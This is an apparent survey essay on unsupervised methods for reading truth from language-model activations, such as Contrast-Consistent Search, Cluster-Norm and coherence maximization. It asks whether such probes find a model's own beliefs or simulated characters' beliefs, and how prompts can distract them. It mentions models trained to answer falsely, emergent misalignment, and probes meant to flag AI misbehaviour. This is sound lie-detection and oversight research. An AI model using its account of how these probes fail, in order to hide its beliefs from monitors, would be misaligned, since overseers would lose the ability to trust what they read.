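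Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reached the same conclusion in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, a few months before the theorems. They observe that for any statement x and any property P, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, is one. A probe might therefore detect "true and commonly believed" instead of "true". The equation is correct, but it doesn't quite support their example, because CCS compares a feature's value for x with its value for the negation of x. If x is a truth that few people believe, then neither x nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so both values are 0 and the consistency loss is at its maximum. Their other example, "believed by most people", works better, because most people usually accept either a statement or its negation.

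Levinstein and Herrmann also say that requiring all the axioms of probability would exclude some of these properties but "will not come close to isolating truth". Majority opinion, for example, can break the axioms. Suppose one person believes A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B. Most accept A and most accept B, but most reject "A and B", so majority opinion breaks the rule for "and". But the share of people who believe each statement always obeys the laws of probability if every person is consistent and has an opinion on everything. Here the share is 2/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/3 for "A and B", and the shares for the four combinations of accepting or rejecting A and B sum to one. A feature that tracks these shares would be a human simulator of the kind Christiano and colleagues feared, and no axiom of probability would exclude it.

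Extra rules also carry a risk. Hänni warned that with too many relations "you're in danger of assuming something about the model's conceptual framework which isn't true", and the search may then look for something that isn't there. If the model also simulates other believers, the search may find their beliefs instead of the model's own. Suppose the model is confident of A and of B but, like many people, makes mistakes about compound claims such as "A and B". A search with strict rules might miss the model's own beliefs and find its representation of a careful logician.

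How serious this problem is depends on how coherent models are. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's different outputs fit a single underlying state of belief. Describing early language models this way wasn't clearly useful, but highly capable models were coherent enough for the description to predict their behaviour well. That supports the first step of the argument for current models, at least for their outputs.

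Hänni compares CCS to the coherence theory of truth, the theory that statements are true if they fit together in the right way. The standard objection is that many incompatible sets of statements fit together equally well. He compares labeled examples to the correspondence theory, the theory that truth is agreement with the world. Labels would exclude someone who thinks the Sun orbits the Earth, but not a human simulator.

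### How many rivals there are

Even if logical consistency can't distinguish a model's own beliefs from other viewpoints it represents, there might be few enough candidates to check one by one. Burns relied on this possibility in a companion post, expecting about three truth-like features in a very capable model: what people think, what a well-intentioned superhuman system would think, and what a badly intentioned one would think. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, doubted that there would be so few. Huben pointed out that language models are very good at role-play and might represent hundreds of viewpoints, such as those of a superhuman anarchist and a superhuman liberal, which "disagree in complicated overlapping ways".

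Choosing among a few hundred candidates takes eight or nine bits, which is within the ten Burns was willing to accept. The difficulty is getting information that picks out the model's own beliefs. As Burns suggested, questions that no person can answer would help rule out human opinion, but they would not rule out Huben's superhuman characters, who would answer them confidently.

Repeated search can also miss some of the candidates. Each new feature has to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, but most believers agree about most things. Two features that agree on 95% of evenly balanced yes-no questions have a correlation of 0.9, so once the search had found one, it would exclude the other. If it found a simulated expert's beliefs first, it might never find the model's own.

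Farquhar and colleagues also reject the wager. They argue that models can represent many features, and that features for superstitions and for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people help them predict internet text. They expect methods that add more consistency properties to have the same problem, because a simulated agent's beliefs will satisfy those properties too.

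This doesn't fully answer Burns, whose point was that a model has little reason to track a particular person's opinion unless the prompt brings it up. A model might be able to represent thousands of believers but represent only a few while reading any one text. The argument depends on how many it represents in the texts used for the search, and neither side measured that. Huben left open the possibility that the model's own knowledge has a stronger signal than the other truth-like features, and asked for experiments to test this. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* doesn't test it. Laurito and colleagues designed their method to remove distracting features, and they say it doesn't separate knowledge from simulated knowledge.

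### What would make a belief the model's own

All of this assumes that a model has beliefs of its own. One objection is that a base model, trained only to predict text, has none. Its training rewards it for imitating whoever wrote the text, so any belief found in it belongs to a simulated writer or is at best an average over writers. On this view, CCS can't be faulted for not separating the model's own beliefs from simulated ones, because the model has only simulated ones. Only later training to play a consistent assistant could give it a point of view.

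Murray Shanahan makes a related argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and people track the truth because doing so helps them achieve it. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text. This is a good reply to the claim that a predictor can't represent truth, but a weaker one to the claim about simulated writers, since a model might track the truth only to predict what well-informed writers would say.

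The philosophical paper *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (January 2026) defends realism about the characters, the view that they and their minds emerge as a user and a language model each try to predict the other. If that is right, "the model's own beliefs" could mean the beliefs of the assistant character or those of the underlying network, and researchers would have to specify which they were looking for.

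Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that we can explain any behaviour by attributing bizarre enough beliefs to an agent, so attributing beliefs is useful only relative to some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe. Consistency is part of such a standard, so it helps us decide whether a representation is a belief, but it is little use for working out whose belief it is.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

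- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is consistent across negations, compounds and rephrasings.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model uses it, in the way one uses beliefs, to determine its output.

They regard coherence alone as too weak, because "true in some other possible world" satisfies it as well as truth does. They also require that the model use the representation, a requirement that CCS lacks. Their earlier paper gives the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can forecast accurately by reversing the uncle's predictions. These forecasts contain information from the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can extract information from a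 model without finding the model's beliefs. Researchers can test for use by altering the representation and checking whether the model's answers change accordingly.

Even so, a model's representation of a simulated expert's beliefs could meet all four requirements. When a model writes Darwin's side of a conversation, it presumably uses some representation of what Darwin believed to choose the words. To separate the expert's beliefs from the model's own, one would look for the representation that the model relies on across many roles. Herrmann and Levinstein point in this direction when they remark that true beliefs help a model both to inform people and to deceive them.

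Hänni and colleagues had proposed a similar experimental check in their request for comments. They would use labels to find how a model represents truth according to, for example, North Korean state news, and repeat this for many simulated agents. If these representations all shared a property that the feature found by CCS lacked, that would be evidence that CCS hadn't just found another simulated agent.

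Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained truth probes with labels and tested whether the probes' scores changed when a model played a historical figure. For each of 15 characters, they wrote false statements that the character would have accepted. One of the statements for Darwin was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

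Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it identify itself as the character 98% of the time, but raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough method, which trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice, raised that score by 0.12 and led the model to defend the false beliefs 62% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% after the simpler fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning makes a model broadly malicious, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people behind them by 0.28.

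So ordinary role-play changes what the model says much more than it changes this feature. This is encouraging for Hänni's recipe because it suggests adding the requirement that a feature for the model's own beliefs should give a statement nearly the same value whichever character the model is playing. That requirement would rule out a feature for the current character's beliefs.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. The scores give some reason to suspect this. After the simpler fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, when the model wasn't yet playing a character. Even 0.38 is well above the score of the average false statement. A feature for what educated people believe today would also be just as stable across roles as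 the model's own beliefs. The researchers can't distinguish the two with this experiment, because they trained the probes on statements whose truth people already knew.

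## What the probes find in experiments

The theorems leave open whether training produces probes that detect something other than truth. Experiments since 2023 mostly suggest that it does when another feature of the texts is more salient than truth.

### How little the consistency loss contributes

Scott Emmons argued in May 2023 that the contrast pairs, not the losses, account for most of the accuracy of Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Two simpler methods that Burns and colleagues tried, including the one based on principal components, reach about 97% to 98% of CCS's accuracy. This ratio slightly overstates how close they come, because guessing already gets half the answers right. If we count only accuracy above 50%, they reach roughly 90% to 93% of CCS's level. Emmons thought that even the remaining gap might have nothing to do with consistency, since CCS also learns an offset and the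 simpler methods don't.

*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* supports Emmons with a different measurement. Two independent methods that are each 80% accurate should give the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). In every case, CCS and the principal-component method agreed more often than this calculation predicts. That fits the view that the CCS loss adds little, although two good methods might also agree because they fail on the same hard questions.

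Fabien Roger had found other problems in March 2023, using UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets that each model handled well. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, so 50% is too low a baseline for judging CCS. Some trained CCS probes had a higher loss on new texts than a probe that always outputs 0.4. They often rated both answers to a question as true, or both as false, and still picked the right one when Roger averaged the two values. Since these probes were inconsistent, their accuracy can't have come from consistency.

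Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After twenty rounds, accuracy had fallen only slightly. This seems to count against the idea that models have few truth-like features, but Burns replied that the twenty probes might all sort statements the same way. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes will separate them.

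Burns also cited Roger's finding that removing a single direction, the one from the average false text to the average true text, reduced every probe to chance accuracy. Burns took this as a sign of one underlying feature. Another reader then made artificial data with two independent clues to the right answer and showed that removing this one direction hid both, so the number of truth-like features remained unclear.

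### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tried to produce probes that find something unrelated to truth, which would be a much more serious problem than twenty probes that agree with one another. They did this by adding distractions to the prompts. They used T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In each setting they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights and reported all 50, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the probe with the lowest loss.

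Their simplest distraction was a random word. Each prompt contained a film review and ended with "positive" or "negative", and they added "Banana" or "Shed" after that, using the same word for both texts in a pair. On Chinchilla, every unsupervised method's accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The principal-component method detected the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. Probes trained with labels could still detect the sentiment, so the activations still contained that information.

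The effect was weaker when the task was to identify the topic of a text. The right answer remained more salient in Chinchilla's activations than the added word, and the principal-component method did well. The effect was also weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, possibly because of its instruction training.

The second experiment added a stated opinion to the prompt, which is more natural than adding "Banana" and more likely to occur in a real dataset. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and said that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. It then asked "What do you think?" The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion. One mention of her view was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several.

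This looks like the failure that Hänni and colleagues feared, in which the search finds a simulated person's beliefs. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. That would not require any representation of what Alice believes.

In their third experiment, the prompt never gives Alice's opinion on the final question, so simple matching can't explain the results. The prompt shows Alice classifying texts correctly, except that she avoids the answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics. The principal-component method still gave the right answers, as did the probes on T5-FLAN-XXL.

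The same researchers also looked for a case where CCS clearly recovered the mistaken beliefs of people with a particular political stance. Their probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy, so they couldn't show that it did. The evidence that CCS finds simulated beliefs is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it can be distracted.

In the last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added no distraction. They asked Chinchilla whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true or false, either plainly or after an instruction to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths. The unsupervised probes were more accurate with the instruction. Attributing the instruction to a "Professor Smith" made little difference. The researchers argue that a method for detecting knowledge shouldn't depend on how the prompt is worded, and that there is no principled way to choose the best prompt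 when the right answers are unknown.

### Why a word in both halves of a pair can win

Sam Marks raised an objection to the "Banana" result after the paper came out. Both texts in a pair contain the same word, so a probe that detects the word gives them the same value, but the consistency loss requires opposite values. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, answered that the probe detects the exclusive or (XOR) of the word and the answer, which is 1 when exactly one of two things holds.

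The table shows how this works if "Banana" and "positive" count as 1 and "Shed" and "negative" as 0.

| End of the text | Word | Answer | XOR | XOR after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 | −½ |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 | +½ |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 1 | 1 | +½ |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ |

Normalization removes the answer, because every "positive" text has the same value for it. The XOR averages ½ among both the "positive" and the "negative" texts, so subtracting the average only shifts the values. The two texts in each pair now have opposite values, as the consistency loss requires. A probe with a large weight on the XOR direction has almost no loss, and its averaged prediction depends only on whether the word is "Banana" or "Shed".

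In *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, Huben had already warned that normalization might not be enough to leave only truth-like features. Truth is also a combination of the review's sentiment and the answer, so any normalization that removed all such combinations would remove truth too.

Rohin Shah's explanation works only if the model has a separate direction for the XOR of "positive" and "Banana", and there is no obvious reason it would. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, set out to refute the claim that models generally represent such XORs, but concluded that "Rohin was right and I was wrong". Linear probes could read XORs from LLaMA-2-13B even when the XORs had no obvious use.

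But in the discussion under Marks's post, one reader reported trying a different model and getting over 90% accuracy on the single features but at most 75% on their XOR. Another reader noted that 75% is possible without any XOR direction, because "or" and "exclusive or" agree in three of the four cases.

The participants also disagreed about why these directions exist. A model might compute many combinations early because later steps could need any of them. The directions might instead be a side effect of the model representing one feature slightly differently when another is present. A small experiment supports the second explanation, since XORs also appeared in random, untrained networks whose inputs contained some duplication.

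This matters for Hänni's bet that the features a model has learned would exclude contrived ones. If the XORs are side effects, he could say they aren't real features because the model doesn't compute in terms of them. But the search covers everything a linear probe can read, including the XORs.

A mathematical argument in the same discussion implies a limit on how many XORs can be readable, because making every XOR of n features readable takes roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions. For 30 features that is about 33,000, over six times the 5,120 in LLaMA-2-13B's activations. Shah also expects most XORs to be less salient than the features they combine. Marks wrote that he would feel better about CCS if XORs turned out not to matter in practice, because a feature for what Alice believes seems manageable to him, but arbitrary combinations of features don't.

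### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues, including Hänni, found a way to remove some of these combinations without removing truth. Their variance calculation implies that the same salient features interfere with both CCS and the principal-component method, so they tried to remove those features before training any probe.

Their method, Cluster-Norm, first averages the two activation vectors of each pair. One text in the pair is true and the other false, so truth largely cancels out. The answer and the XOR cancel too, but the added word doesn't, because it is the same in both texts. A clustering algorithm applied to these averages can therefore separate the "Banana" pairs from the "Shed" pairs without being given either word. The method then normalizes each cluster separately, subtracting the average "positive" activation from the "positive" texts and the average "negative"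 activation from the "negative" ones. In the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" text has an XOR of 0 and every "negative" text has an XOR of 1, so this subtraction removes the XOR. Truth remains because each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews.

Hänni and colleagues repeated the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues on Mistral-7B, training on 70% of the examples and testing on the rest. The table gives average accuracy on sentiment.

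| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Principal component with Cluster-Norm | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Probe with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The gains with random words are large, even though the researchers used ordinary normalization on the test examples, so the probes had to work without the clusters. The results with Alice's opinion are less clear. Clustering helped CCS a lot but hardly changed the principal-component method, and on one of the six models, Phi-2, it made CCS worse. It is also hard to reconcile the paper's claim that Alice's opinion influenced only a few ordinary CCS probes on Mistral with its finding that most of the probes did no better than chance on sentiment.

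Laurito and colleagues couldn't replicate the result of the experiment in which Alice avoids the answer "company". No probe on Mistral learned her opinion, and most were highly accurate even with ordinary CCS, although the model's own answers about companies fell from 96% correct to 39%. The model's output followed Alice while the probes still found the right answer, which is much closer to what Burns and colleagues had hoped for than the earlier test with misleading prompts. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the difference from Chinchilla is due to size, and that a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't represent Alice's implied opinion clearly enough for it to be salient. If so, the method may become less reliable as models improve.

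Cluster-Norm didn't make the probes less sensitive to the prompt. On CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims, CCS on Mistral was 66% accurate with the plain prompt, 73% with the instruction to be literal and careful, and 76% with the Professor Smith prompt. With Cluster-Norm, the figures were 65%, 74% and 76%, so Laurito and colleagues say the method doesn't separate knowledge from simulated knowledge.

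A less worrying interpretation is that the plain prompt only makes information about truth less salient. It doesn't seem to remove that information, since probes trained with labels were 81% accurate with all three prompts.

Other evidence suggests that some knowledge remains readable whatever the model outputs. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to give wrong answers in certain contexts. In the middle layers, probes trained on truthful contexts, with or without labels, generalized well to contexts where the model answered falsely. So unsupervised probes don't always follow the output or the character in the prompt. But people could check the answers in this experiment too, so it can't show what a probe would find on questions nobody can answer.

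### Labels that predict one another

The CCS loss treats each pair separately, which is why any labelling of the questions can satisfy it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced a method in 2025 that does connect the questions, called internal coherence maximization. It doesn't use a probe. It searches for a set of true-false labels for a whole dataset, then fine-tunes the model on them. The score of a set of labels is

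U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of inconsistencies

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the pretrained model can predict each label yᵢ for an example xᵢ after seeing the other labels. The last term counts how often the labels break simple rules, for example by marking two different answers to a maths problem as both true. The weight α sets the balance between the two.

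The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the current ones, repairs any inconsistencies, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on.

The table gives percentages of correct answers for Llama 3.1 models.

| Task | CCS | Coherence maximization | Training on labels |
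|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The labels for the last task came from individual human annotators, and the method did better without them. These results are far better than anything CCS achieved, though the comparison isn't quite fair because fine-tuning a whole model is more powerful than training a linear probe. The score on TruthfulQA is evidence that the method didn't simply adopt popular misconceptions.

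Here too, the search finds the concept mainly through mutual predictability, and the consistency rules play a supporting role. Without the rules, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse. On the choice between replies, however, the search without the rules almost always gave every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable but useless.

Mutual predictability should exclude coin-toss labellings, since one toss doesn't help predict another. But a simple, irrelevant rule would probably pass, such as labelling questions by whether they begin with "Is" or "Are", and so would the consistent opinions of a simulated person. Again, which labelling the method finds depends on salience. The researchers demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only to judge which poem was better, and the method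 did no better than guessing. No method could have guessed this preference from the prompt, but the example shows that coherence maximization finds what the model already associates with the task, which may not be what the researchers want.

### Tests on harder datasets

Canavan and colleagues argue that datasets in earlier work made unsupervised methods look too good, because truth was usually the most salient feature. In 2026 they tested CCS, the principal-component method, several ways of prompting, probes trained with labels on an easy task (comparing numbers), and combinations of these. One of the prompting methods, bootstrapping, repeatedly puts the model's own answers into the prompt as examples. It is related to coherence maximization but takes less compute.

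They first gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem and asked which was better. Then they added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the answers, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution lowered most scores by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. One would expect this ordering if the methods find whatever is most salient. Cluster-Norm, which had helped with Alice's opinion, did not appreciably help with the professor's.

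In their test with political statements, each statement had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method mostly predicted leaning. When it asked about accuracy, all of them still predicted leaning except the ensembles, which combine many principal components. The probes trained on number comparisons failed too, so labels for an easy task weren't enough to direct the search towards truth. This failure is more serious than the one with "Banana", because the distraction was already in the data and a researcher without labels might never notice it.

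CCS and the principal-component method did at least as well when trained only on wrong solutions as when trained on a balanced set. This is hard to explain, because every text that calls a wrong solution correct is false, so normalization should remove truth together with the answer word. With only correct solutions, both methods did worse, as expected. Perhaps the model detects some mistakes more easily than others, which would leave some variation in truth for the probes to find.

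Imbalance hurt performance more when the task was to spot malicious sequences of computer commands. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method rated a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one more than 75% of the time. Probes trained on number comparisons reached 87% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 67% with the smaller one. The imbalance resembles what developers would face in practice, since examples of an AI system misbehaving are likely to be rare.

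The methods were also overconfident. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, they gave both about equally extreme scores, although the opinions have no objectively correct answer. CCS partly sorted the examples by dataset.

Canavan and colleagues found no method that handled all these problems reliably. Combining methods helped in some cases, notably with the political statements. They didn't test consistency properties more sophisticated than those in CCS and bootstrapping, so their results don't cover the longer lists of constraints that Hänni proposed.
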